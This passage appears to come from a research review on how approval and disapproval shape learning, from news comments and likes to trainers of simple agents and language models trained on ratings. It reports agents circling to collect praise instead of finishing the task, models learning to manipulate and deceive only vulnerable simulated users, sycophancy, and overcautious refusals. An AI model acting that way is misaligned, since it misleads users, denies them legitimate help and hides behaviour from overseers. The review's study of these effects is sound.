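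The model's measure of quality is also based on the votes. A comment scores highly if it uses language that the site's readers tend to reward. If an author responded to down-votes by defending an unpopular opinion more bluntly, the model might score their comments lower even if the argument was sound. Cheng and colleagues checked the model against people who labelled 171 comments as good or bad without seeing the votes. Its scores explained about 25% of the variation in those labels, twice as much as the actual votes did. So the model measures more than popularity, but not precisely enough to show whether a particular author was right to ignore the crowd.

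### Likes, shares and posting

When people's only feedback is a number of likes, their behaviour looks more like ordinary reward learning. In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) analysed over a million posts by 4,168 users of Instagram and three forums about fashion and gardening to test whether people post sooner when their recent posts have earned more likes.

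In their model, users choose the time between posts, τ, by weighing the effort of posting in quick succession against the likes they miss by waiting. Suppose the effort is C/τ and the loss from waiting is R × τ, where R is the average rate of likes. The sum of the two is lowest at τ = √(C/R), so if the rate of likes quadruples, the best interval between posts halves. Users don't know R in advance but learn it from prediction errors.

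The learning model fitted about 70% of Instagram users better than a model in which likes had no effect. Instagram users waited about 18% less time between posts, or about eight hours less, when the estimated rate of likes was high than when it was low. On the three forums, the wait was 8% to 18% shorter.

Likes could predict posting without causing it. Someone on holiday, for instance, may post more often and receive more likes because they have more attractive pictures. To test for a causal effect, Lindström and colleagues ran an experiment in which 176 people posted humorous images in a 25-minute online session. Each post received between 0 and 9 likes in one half of the session and between 10 and 19 in the other. The average time between posts was 10.9% longer in the half with fewer likes.

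The experiment shows that likes can affect how often people post, at least for half an hour. Neither the experiment nor the field data measured whether people changed what they posted to get more likes. Getting few likes is also not the same as disapproval, because people may not have noticed the picture.

In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) trained a program to detect moral outrage in tweets and applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. About half of the users had tweeted about a disputed nomination to the US Supreme Court, and the rest about an airline that had dragged a passenger off a plane. When a user's outraged tweets received twice as many likes and shares as usual, the user expressed about 2–3% more outrage on the next day they tweeted. The researchers adjusted for how often users tweeted,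 how many followers they had and the feedback on their other tweets.

Users expressed more outrage after feedback that was better than their average over the previous week. After worse-than-average feedback, outrage fell in the first group of users but showed no reliable change in the second. Brady and colleagues suggest that people notice likes more easily than a lack of likes. If so, users of a platform without down-votes would learn little about what others dislike.

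The researchers acknowledge that these data can't establish cause and effect. A continuing scandal could give users more to be angry about and their followers more reason to approve, although the result held when the researchers accounted for events on particular days. Users in politically extreme networks expressed more outrage, whatever their own politics, but angry people may also choose to follow extreme accounts. The brain mechanism is also uncertain, and the review *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* describes the link between engagement with morally charged posts and reward processing as hypothetical.

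Two experiments with 120 people each tested whether likes influence what people choose to post. Participants first scrolled through a fictional network's tweets, which were either mostly outraged or all neutral. They then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one. In the first experiment, outraged tweets received more likes, and participants learned to choose them more often. In the second, participants who had seen neutral tweets received more likes for neutral ones and learned to choose those.

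Participants who had seen an outraged network already mostly chose outraged tweets on their first turn, and they learned less from the likes that followed. They had apparently worked out what people in the network wanted by watching them. This matters for interpreting real feedback, because someone who already knows what followers want may tailor every post to them without reacting to any particular like.

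The experimenters told participants to get as many likes as they could, so the participants' choices show that people can learn which opinions attract approval, but not how far they would depart from their own opinions to get it. To measure that, a study could pay participants for posting what they sincerely believed while likes favoured the opposite opinion.

### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement between the field studies comes from different definitions of reward. Lindström and colleagues counted likes, while Cheng and colleagues used the share of up-votes. A CNN comment with seven up-votes and three down-votes counts as negatively rated even though seven people liked it, while an ignored comment received no likes. If commenters respond to the number of up-votes, they should post more after a negatively rated comment like this one than after an ignored one, as Cheng and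 colleagues found. The number of up-votes doesn't explain why negatively rated commenters posted more often than praised ones. They may have come back to defend themselves or because they enjoyed the argument.

The reason for disapproval was clearer in the laboratory experiments than on the news sites. A player in the public-goods game knew that the others wanted a larger contribution, and a restaurant guest who saw an angry face could guess that the tip was too small, but a down-vote could be an objection to an author's facts, manners or politics. Down-votes also came from readers whom the author might never meet again, and free disapproval had less effect in the public-goods game when groups changed every round. Instructions and payments also gave laboratory participants a reason to care about the result, whereas commenters may have been writing mainly to provoke.

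An experiment on a real site could separate the effect of down-votes from the effect of whatever prompted them. The site would record down-votes as usual but hide them from a random half of the authors. If authors who never saw their down-votes also wrote worse comments afterward, the votes could not have caused that decline. The comment system that Cheng and colleagues studied later hid down-votes, so comparing authors before and after that change would be a weaker version of the same test.

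## Experiments with people training artificial agents

Researchers write the rule by which an artificial agent learns from human trainers, whereas they can't inspect the rule by which a news commenter learns from down-votes. They still have to find out how the trainers use praise and blame. The classic experiments date from 2009 to 2019 and used small simulated worlds and simple robots, so they aren't a guide to what current agents can do.

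Suppose a robot turns left at a junction and its trainer presses a button marked "bad", which sends the robot the number −1. The robot's designer has to decide what that number means.

### A score to predict or a label on the action

TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) treats a trainer's −1 as a sample of the trainer's private scoring system. The agent learns to predict the score the trainer would give each action in each situation, then picks the action with the highest prediction. It considers only the next score when choosing. Because people need a moment to react, TAMER spreads each score over the agent's last few actions. Knox and Stone (2014) describe the method in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*.

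Advise, an algorithm that Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues introduced in *Policy Shaping*, treats "bad" as the label "wrong" on the action. It assumes that the trainer knows the right action and that a fraction C of the labels are correct. If Δ is the number of "right" labels on an action minus the number of "wrong" ones, then

P(action is right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8, two "wrong" labels and no "right" ones give Δ = −2 and a probability of 1/17 (about 0.06), which matches the information model.

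An Advise agent also learns from rewards in its environment. Suppose these have led it to give action A a probability of 80% and action B 20%. If exactly one of the two actions is right, a label against A counts in favour of B, so the trainer's labels give A a probability of 1/17 and B 16/17. Advise multiplies the two sources together:

A: 0.8 × 1/17 = 0.047

B: 0.2 × 16/17 = 0.188

After rescaling, A has a probability of 0.047/(0.047 + 0.188) = 20%. One scolding would have left the agent undecided between A and B, and the second makes it favor B, contrary to what it had learned from the environment. If both actions could be right, the labels would give no information about B, and A would end up at 32%. With a trainer whose labels are correct only 55% of the time, A would still have a probability of 73% after two scoldings.

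Advise allows for careless trainers, but it treats every wrong label as a random error. A trainer who dislikes the better action, A, will object to it repeatedly, and the agent will count each objection as new evidence against A. At C = 0.8, four objections reduce a 99% preference for A to 28%. The agent will keep preferring A only if evidence for it from the environment accumulates faster than the objections.

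### Feedback that depends on past behaviour

TAMER and Advise both assume that a trainer judges the same action in the same situation by a fixed standard. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. Each participant had either a "bad" dog that walked straight across the green squares, an "alright" dog that avoided them by a detour, or a "good" dog that took the shortest permitted route. The researchers told participants which kind of dog they had and showed them examples.

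After every step, participants moved a slider between punishments, such as a mild electric shock, and rewards, such as treats. The researchers recorded the responses on a scale from −50 to 50. Each dog kept to its usual behaviour for two walks, but on the third, every dog took the "alright" route. Participants therefore judged the same first step after three different histories.

| Dog's behaviour on the first two walks | Mean feedback on the first step of the third walk | Median |
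| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Participants gave clearly different feedback after a bad history than after either of the other histories. The evidence that they praised the formerly bad dog is weaker (p < 0.05 on a one-sided test), and MacGlashan and colleagues don't report how many people took part.

They call this policy-dependent feedback and propose that it resembles a quantity called the advantage:

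advantage of an action = value of the action − average value of what the learner currently does

Suppose the bad, alright and good routes are worth 0, 6 and 10 points. The alright route then has an advantage of 6 for a dog that always takes the bad route and −4 for a dog that always takes the good one. A trainer with the same goal throughout can therefore praise the dog for taking the alright route while it is an improvement and scold the dog for it later.

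For a dog that already takes the alright route, however, the advantage is zero, so the theory predicts no feedback. Participants scolded this dog at least as harshly as the one that had got worse, perhaps because they were losing patience with a dog that hadn't improved. The experiment supports the claim that feedback depends on the learner's history, but the advantage formula doesn't fully describe how.

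MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), that treats feedback as an advantage. In a simple softmax version, feedback f on an action with probability P changes the learner's preference for that action by

α × f × (1 − P)

Praise always makes the action more likely, scolding always makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. Praise has little effect on an action the learner already takes nearly every time, which suits trainers who stop praising a behaviour once the learner has mastered it.

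In TAMER, weak praise can act as a punishment. In one test, MacGlashan and colleagues used many rapid rewards to teach a robot to stay still when it saw a ball. They also taught it to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for staying, it moved forward. Suppose that TAMER predicted a reward of 10 for staying and 6 for moving. A single reward of 1 for staying gives a prediction error of −9. At a learning rate of 0.5, this lowers the prediction for staying to 5.5, which is below the prediction for moving.

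The same kind of robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in less than two minutes. With TAMER, it learned the three simple ones but not the two that the trainer had to build up from parts, such as going back and forth between the ball and the cylinder. One of the researchers did all the training, using the strategies that COACH was designed to exploit, so the result doesn't show how well an ordinary user would do.

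The original version of COACH ignores discounting, as Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) point out in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*. For example, if a learner discounts rewards by a factor of 0.8 per step, a reward of 2 units four steps away is worth about 0.82 units now, so the learner should choose 1 unit immediately instead. COACH would wait for the 2 units. Shah and colleagues proved that a corrected version converges whether trainers give immediate rewards, mark actions as correct or incorrect, or report advantages. The proof assumes that a trainer follows one of these schemes consistently, and this kind of algorithm does not always find the best available policy.

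*Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, a survey by Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), describes research in which some trainers mainly rewarded correct actions and ignored incorrect ones, while others mainly punished or gave little feedback. Silence therefore suggests a mistake when it comes from a trainer who mainly rewards, but a correct action when it comes from one who mainly punishes. In another experiment, telling trainers how the agent would interpret silence changed what they meant by it.

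### Praise that keeps an agent from finishing

An agent that plans ahead to maximize the total praise it receives can learn to avoid finishing its task. Suppose a trainer praises a robot for each step towards a door and says little when it steps back. The robot may collect more praise by walking in circles than by going through the door, because the session ends there and the praise stops. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem. TAMER avoids it by considering only the next score. The simulated bicycle rode in circles because of the same fault, though here the extra reward comes from a person's encouragement.

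The incentive to circle depends on the discount factor, γ. If circling earns 0.5 points per step on average, it is worth 0.5/(1 − γ) in total, which is about 1.7 at γ = 0.7, 5 at γ = 0.9 and 50 at γ = 0.99. A robot that can collect a final reward of 10 by going through the door will do so at γ = 0.9 but will circle at γ = 0.99.

Trainers seem to praise freely enough for this to matter. Knox and Stone reviewed data from 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or drive a simulated car up a hill. Forty-five gave more praise than punishment, including trainers whose Tetris agents could barely clear a line.

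Forty-two people then trained a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 squares, using one key for reward and another for punishment. Each robot learned to predict its trainer's scores as TAMER does, but chose actions by adding up predicted future scores, weighted by a discount factor between 0 and 1. The higher the discount factor, the less often the robots reached the water. In 35 of the 42 cases, the trainer's scores created at least one loop of moves that a robot with a discount factor of 1 would have chosen over reaching the water.

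More disapproval helped prevent such loops, but not reliably. In the seven cases without a loop, the trainers had given less than 0.63 units of reward for every unit of punishment, but half of the trainers who punished more than they rewarded still created a loop. One trainer of a robot with γ = 0.9 remarked that only the punishment key seemed to work.

In a separate analysis, Knox and Stone used the recorded feedback of 19 trainers to retrain the simulated car with different discount factors. At γ = 1, every car performed as badly as the task allowed while collecting more predicted praise than at γ = 0. The trainers had taught a short-sighted car and might have given different feedback to one that circled. But the result shows that an agent can get better at earning approval while getting worse at its task.

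An agent that considers only the next score avoids this problem but needs more supervision, because the trainer has to guide every step. Knox and Stone also tried moving the robot back to the start whenever it reached the water, without ending the task, so that reaching the water no longer cut off the praise. Robots with discount factors of 0.7 to 0.99 then did about as well as those that considered only the next score.

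The far-sighted robots also learned more about the purpose of the task. When Knox and Stone blocked the usual route, 9 of the 19 successfully trained robots with γ = 0.99 found another way to the water, while none of those with γ below 0.9 did. But these robots could recalculate the value of every square many times between steps, which is impractical in a large task. When the researchers made the robot concentrate on squares near its current position, the median number of steps it took to first reach the water rose from 70 to 250. They suspect that early praise made familiar squares look better than squares the robot hadn't explored.

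### What trainers are trying to say

A trainer who wanted to give a reward-seeking agent good incentives would avoid these loops. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues tested whether people avoid them. Participants watched 24 virtual dogs each take one step on a grid of nine tiles, and rewarded or punished each step. The dogs were supposed to learn to follow a path to a house without entering the garden.

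The researchers also asked participants what a dog would think of various combinations of feedback. Of the 39 participants, 25 thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by two words of praise to no feedback. Judged by their own answers, 36 participants had given feedback that would make at least one loop worthwhile for a dog that wanted rewards. A second experiment with 80 people had much the same result, whether the scale used only physical rewards and punishments or only words.

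Ho and colleagues conclude that people mainly use praise and blame to communicate which actions are right. On this view, the trainer praises each correct step to show the dog that the step is right, so it doesn't matter that a dog seeking as much praise as possible would have a reason to walk in circles.

Participants could also have created the loops by accident. They saw only one step from each dog, so a teacher who meant to offer incentives might easily have overlooked the loops those incentives created. In later experiments, participants taught learners over many steps, including some learners that did maximise rewards, and Ho and colleagues report the same strong tendency to communicate. If people had only overlooked the loops, they should have changed their feedback after watching a learner exploit them.

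Participants also communicated in different ways. In the first experiment, 15 of the 39 participants broadly rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction. They may have meant that the path was permitted, or planned to teach the dog to stay on the path before teaching it where to go. Advise would interpret praise for a backward step as meaning that the step was correct, so treating feedback as communication doesn't help much if the learner misinterprets it.

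The difference between giving feedback as an incentive and giving it as communication matters only when one action leads to another. Ho and colleagues note that if a learner makes a single choice, such as which lever to press, both accounts can predict the same feedback. Likewise, a thumbs-down on a single chatbot answer is little evidence of whether the person meant it as an incentive or as communication.

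### Combining trainers' feedback with other rewards

Many agents trained by a person also receive reward from their environment, such as the score in a game, and the trainer may disapprove of an action that scores well. Knox and Stone tried eight methods of combining the trainer's feedback with this reward. According to Griffith and colleagues, two of these methods, action biasing and control sharing, consistently did best. Both use the feedback to influence which action the agent chooses, without changing the environment's rewards.

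Suppose an agent has learned from the environment that action A is worth 6 and action B is worth 4, and suppose a trainer's objection to A counts as −3. With action biasing, the agent subtracts the 3 only when choosing, so it compares 3 with 4 and picks B. The weight on the trainer's feedback declines over time, and once it falls below two-thirds, the agent returns to A. With control sharing, the agent instead takes the trainer's favourite action in some fraction of its choices, and this fraction also declines.

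The older method, reward shaping, adds the −3 to the reward. This lowers the agent's estimate of A, and the hot stove effect can keep the estimate low even after the penalty fades.

Griffith and colleagues compared these three methods with Advise in small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. A simulated teacher labelled actions as right or wrong, so the researchers could control how often it made mistakes. The table gives each method's gain in Pac-Man over an agent that received no feedback.

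| Method | Teacher always right | Teacher right 80% of the time, labels half of the actions | Teacher right 55% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advise | 0.77 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| Action biasing | 0.58 | 0.25 | −0.33 |
| Reward shaping | 0.54 | 0.17 | −0.47 |
| Control sharing | 0.34 | −0.18 | −2.87 |

Advise did best with a perfect teacher, and a very unreliable one barely harmed its performance. With the moderately reliable teacher, action biasing did better in Pac-Man, but Advise did better in Frogger. Reward shaping sometimes sent the agent into endless loops when feedback was rare or inconsistent. In Pac-Man, the agent moved back and forth between two squares until a ghost came near.

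The comparison favored Advise because Griffith and colleagues gave it the teacher's actual accuracy, while they tuned the other methods for a perfect teacher and kept those settings throughout. A designer who doesn't know the teacher's accuracy could easily trust the teacher too much or too little. When the researchers set Advise to assume that a teacher with 80% accuracy was right only 55% of the time, the agent learned little more than it would have without a teacher. Overestimating the teacher's accuracy sped up learning in these games, but the researchers warn that it can lead to a worse policy if feedback is rare.

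The simulated teacher also made its mistakes at random. No teacher in this comparison objected to the best move every time, so the results don't show which method would cope best with a lasting conflict between the trainer and the score. In such a conflict, action biasing and control sharing would eventually favour the score, because the weight they give the trainer's feedback declines. That is desirable if the trainer is wrong, but not if the trainer objects to something the score doesn't measure.

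Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) describe another approach in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*. One agent learns from the trainer while a second learns from the environment, and a weighted average of their policies determines which action is taken. This keeps the two sources of feedback separate, as in a weighted-sum learner with separate estimates of reward and disapproval, but someone still has to choose the weights.

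### From verdicts to comparisons

Researchers also began asking trainers to compare two pieces of behaviour instead of judging one. Zhang and colleagues' 2021 survey describes a method in which a person watches two clips of an agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The algorithm adds up the predicted rewards in each clip and uses the Bradley–Terry formula to fit these totals to the person's choices. People may need to judge as little as 1% of what the agent does.

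Comparisons should reduce the problem that MacGlashan and colleagues found with the virtual dogs. A trainer who sees the alright route next to the bad one can prefer the alright route regardless of what the dog did before, without deciding whether it deserves praise.

Comparisons between clips of equal length don't show whether the agent should finish the task. If a designer adds 1 point to the reward for every step, both clips gain the same amount and the predicted choices between them stay the same. But in a task that ends at a goal, the extra points could make circling more rewarding than finishing. The designer has to set the overall level of reward in some other way or, as Knox and Stone did, return the agent to the start when it reaches the goal.

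## Experiments with language models trained on ratings

A rater who compares two answers disapproves of one by choosing the other. Researchers have studied which answers raters reject and have trained language models on various kinds of judgements. In several of the training experiments, however, the judgements came from software used in place of people.

### Which answers raters reject

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provides early evidence that raters favour agreement. The researchers took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of crowdworkers' choices collected by the AI company Anthropic. GPT-4 labelled how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether the answer matched the user's beliefs. The researchers used these labels to predict the crowdworkers' choices and were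 right for 71.3% of a separate set of comparisons, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters chose, though not always the best. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points when the others were held fixed. Strong optimisation can still amplify a preference this small. If agreement wins 56% of otherwise equal comparisons, the reweighting formula raises the rate of agreement with a false belief from 40% to 88% at β = 10.

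Unlike that analysis, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, separated agreement with mistaken users from agreement with users who were right. A language model graded how strongly each answer challenged or endorsed the user's claim, and whether the claim was valid. On 398 test examples, its grades matched people's labels about 92% of the time. The researchers used this grader on HH-RLHF and two other datasets of human choices, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena contains votes by users of a public website, who usually compare answers from two different models. In Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four answers.

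| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen answer agreed more with the user | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both answers agreed equally | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Chosen answer agreed less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| "More" minus "less", valid factual claims | +14.5 points | +14.2 points | +4.1 points |
| "More" minus "less", invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 points | +23.4 points | −2.3 points |

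When one answer agreed with the user more than the other, raters chose it about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. They think this undermines the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter.

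The conclusion fits HH-RLHF and Community Alignment better than Chatbot Arena, where the largest difference Bhattacharjee and colleagues list is for invalid moral claims. Chatbot Arena voters have usually asked the question themselves, which is when Shapira and colleagues expected raters to reward sycophancy most. But the datasets also differ in their questions, instructions and models, so comparing them doesn't test that conjecture. The agreeing answer may also have come from a model that wrote better in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on these choices, so they don't know how much sycophancy that training would have produced.

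Raters may also choose a false answer because they can't tell that it is false. In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 common misconceptions. Crowdworkers chose between an answer that explained the mistake and a persuasive answer that endorsed it, which a reward model had picked as the best of 4,096 attempts. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. They had no internet access. Injured pride is an unlikely reason for their mistakes, because they were not the user in the prompt.

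The researchers also scored the answers with the reward model used to train Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained on both human and AI judgements. The model scored the persuasive falsehood higher than a bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the falsehood, but they scored lower in 45% of the hardest cases. An assistant trained on these scores would therefore have some incentive to explain why the loan calculation is wrong, but little incentive to point out the error without an explanation.

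### Users who hear that they were wrong

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that studied news comments, studied raters who had just received approval or disapproval themselves. In two experiments, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read an answer that either endorsed or criticised that person's conduct. In the third, participants spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up to be sycophantic or critical. The table gives the estimated effect of a sycophantic answer, compared with a critical one, on scales from 1 to 7.

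| | Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style (804 people) | Imagined conflict, AI or human label (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to use the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

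Participants thus rated the answers that made them less willing to apologise more highly. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read endorsement. Participants who believed a person had written the answer rated it more highly, but the label didn't detectably change how much the answer influenced them.

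The preference for endorsement was modest. The confidence interval for quality in the third experiment implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If ratings are normally distributed, a random participant using the sycophantic chatbot would give a higher rating than a random participant using the critical one about 59% of the time, which happens to match the figure from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena.

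Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral answers as endorsement. We therefore can't tell from the ratings whether participants rewarded approval or punished criticism. It was also not established who was at fault in the real conflicts. In an earlier version with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes. Some participants who felt they were in the right may have been correct, and the chatbot's criticism of them may have been unfair. The imagined disputes avoid this problem, because Reddit users had already judged the person to be in the wrong.

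### Bias from the rater's own state

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that sustained stress during annotation changes which answers raters choose. Suppose raters choose the more soothing of two answers 50% of the time when rested and 70% of the time under strain. If they make 30% of their judgements under strain, they choose the soothing answer 56% of the time overall, and a reward model will learn to score it higher.

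Hiring more raters wouldn't remove this bias if they all worked under the same conditions, because their errors would be in the same direction. Shared conditions also make each additional rater less informative. If the correlation between any two raters' errors is 0.1, the average of 100 ratings is only about as precise as the average of nine independent ratings.

The paper presents a hypothesis, five testable predictions and a plan for a pilot study. It reports no data on whether strain changes raters' choices. Its evidence that annotators suffer strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and much less from comparing ordinary answers. A developer could test the idea by giving the same raters the same pairs of answers at the beginning and end of a shift, in random order.

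### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models to earn positive feedback from simulated users, in conversations that represented practical uses of a chatbot. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users when doing so earned positive feedback. When only 2% of users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify those users and behaved appropriately with everyone else.

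The reweighting formula explains why the rarity of vulnerable users does little to stop a model from learning to manipulate them. The formula applies to each prompt separately, so what the model learns to do with one kind of user need not affect what it does with another. Suppose the starting model manipulates 1% of the time, vulnerable users score a manipulative answer 1 unit higher than an honest one, and other users score it 1 unit lower. At β = 10, the trained model manipulates vulnerable users over 99% of the time and almost never manipulates anyone else. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a developer who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none that involve a vulnerable user.

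The calculation holds only if the prompt reveals who is vulnerable and training finds the best policy. By using simulated users, the researchers could run a dangerous experiment without harming anyone, but they had built the vulnerability into those users. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what the training algorithm can learn, but it provides no evidence about how many real users would reward manipulation.

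### Training on an AI judge's disapproval

Bhattacharjee and colleagues replaced the raters with an AI judge and varied what it penalised. They asked Claude Opus to write marking criteria for desirable qualities such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the criteria still penalised disagreement. The supportiveness criteria marked down answers that "challenge the user's position", and the social harmony criteria favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

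For each of 20 qualities, the researchers trained one copy of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on criteria that favoured the quality and another on criteria that favoured its opposite. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to a prompt and makes those with above-average scores more likely. An answer therefore becomes more or less likely depending on how it compares with the model's current output, much as in COACH.

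After 1,000 training steps, the copies trained to show a quality agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test answers on average, compared with 36.9% for the copies trained on the opposite. A copy trained with a neutral judge did so in 37.9%. The copies trained to show the quality had the higher rate for all 20 qualities, and the difference was largest for supportiveness, at 6 percentage points. The average difference rose from 0.3 points at step 10 to 1.1 at step 250 and 1.7 at step 500, and was still growing when training stopped.

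The consistency is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had searched 3,602 values for ones likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. When they picked 20 values at random, the effects went in both directions. The experiment still gives unusually direct evidence about cause, because the two copies in each pair differed only in what the judge rewarded.

### Sycophancy from earlier stages of training

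Sharma and colleagues tracked sycophancy in Claude 2 during its reinforcement learning. The model was already sycophantic at the start, so the ratings used in that training can't explain all of its sycophancy. Two forms became more common as training went on: tailoring comments on a text to whether the user liked it, and repeating a user's mistake about who had written a poem.

They obtained a different result with best-of-N selection, in which the same reward model chose the best of up to 32 answers from another model. This selection made the answers less likely to repeat the user's mistakes about poems or to change facts to suit the user. The same reward model can thus increase or reduce sycophancy, as the covariance theorem allows, because its effect depends on the answers the starting model produces.

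*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in several families of models. In every family, the models became much more likely to validate the user and avoid direct advice during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to follow instructions by imitating example answers. The base models, which had learned only to continue text, already tended to accept the user's framing of a problem. Training on preferences added little or nothing to these tendencies.

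However, base models are hard to compare with finished assistants, and some of their answers in this study were malformed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that one earlier team found sycophancy in base models, but a later attempt to reproduce the finding with OpenAI's base models failed.

Raters may also influence supervised fine-tuning indirectly. If developers take the example answers from a chatbot that learned to please raters, the new model can become sycophantic by imitating those answers, even if no rater ever gives it a thumbs-down.

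### Training for warmth

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, ran a controlled experiment on imitation. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot answers from real conversations to be warmer while preserving their meaning. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o itself, on the rewritten answers using supervised fine-tuning. The training included no disapproval signal from people or reward models.

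The researchers tested the models on trivia, common misconceptions, medical questions and conspiracy theories. Before warmth training, the rate of wrong answers ranged from 4% to 35%. The training raised it by 7.4 percentage points on average, with increases of 8.6 points for medical questions and 4.9 for trivia. The paper's summary gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, well above this average.

The difference in error rate between the warm and original models grew when a prompt called for a kind response. It was 11.9 percentage points when the user expressed sadness and 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model. When the user stated a false belief, the difference was about 11 points, or 12.1 if the prompt also contained an emotional cue.

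To check whether fine-tuning itself caused the extra errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same answers. These models made about as many errors as the originals or fewer, with error rates from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. The warm models gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Most of the warm models did as well as before on general knowledge and mathematics tests, so they had not simply become less capable.

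The rewriting may have caused some of the harm. GPT-4o could have softened corrections or dropped qualifications despite its instructions, in which case the models learned from examples that were less accurate as well as warmer. The researchers compared only 50 of the rewritten answers with the originals. A reward system that favours warmth might have similar effects, but this experiment didn't include one. The experiment shows that a model can become more sycophantic without any training signal that directly rewards agreement.

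### Refusals and needless caution

Disapproval can also make a model too reluctant to help. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, list overly cautious answers among the ways a policy can exploit a reward model's errors. They describe how training typically improves answers at first, then makes them repetitive or overcautious. The disapproval here comes from a reward model that was trained on people's choices but relies on features that don't reflect what people wanted.

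For example, suppose a fifth of questions about opening locks come from burglars. Safety raters give −5 to an answer that helps a burglar, +1 to one that helps someone locked out of a shed, and 0 to a refusal. The wording usually shows who is asking, but the reward model has learned only to recognise the topic. If it gives every helpful answer the average score, 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 1 = −0.2, then helping scores lower than refusing. A model that starts out helping 90% of the time then helps 55% of the time at β = 10 and 14% at β = 20, and four-fifths of the people it refuses have a harmless reason to ask.

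The caution is needless only because the model could have told the two groups apart by their wording. Without that difference, refusing would be the better policy by these raters' standards. A developer might try to correct the reward model with new comparisons, but if the trained model supplies the answers, most will be refusals. Raters will then see few examples of harmless help, so the mistake can persist through the hot stove effect.

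Who does the rating probably matters too. A paid annotator loses nothing when an assistant refuses to answer someone else's question, but the user who asked it may press thumbs-down. User feedback could therefore reduce needless refusals even while it increases sycophancy.

A test for overcaution has to include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Ibrahim and colleagues used the AdvBench benchmark to check that their warm models still refused harmful requests. It suited that purpose, but it can't detect overcaution, because a model that refused every request would get a perfect score.

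### Measurements of sycophancy in 2026

Researchers usually measure sycophancy by writing prompts in which agreement would be a mistake, then asking a language model to grade the answers. SycoDrift, a test by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, contains 3,298 messages from invented users who make a doubtful claim or ask for unwarranted reassurance. The messages vary in subject, stakes, tactics such as flattery and hostility, and how open the user seems to disagreement.

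With no information about the user beyond the message, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across 14 models. These included Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and older models such as GPT-4o. Developers have since released newer models, so these figures don't describe the most capable systems of late 2026. But the wide range shows that language models don't have to be highly sycophantic.

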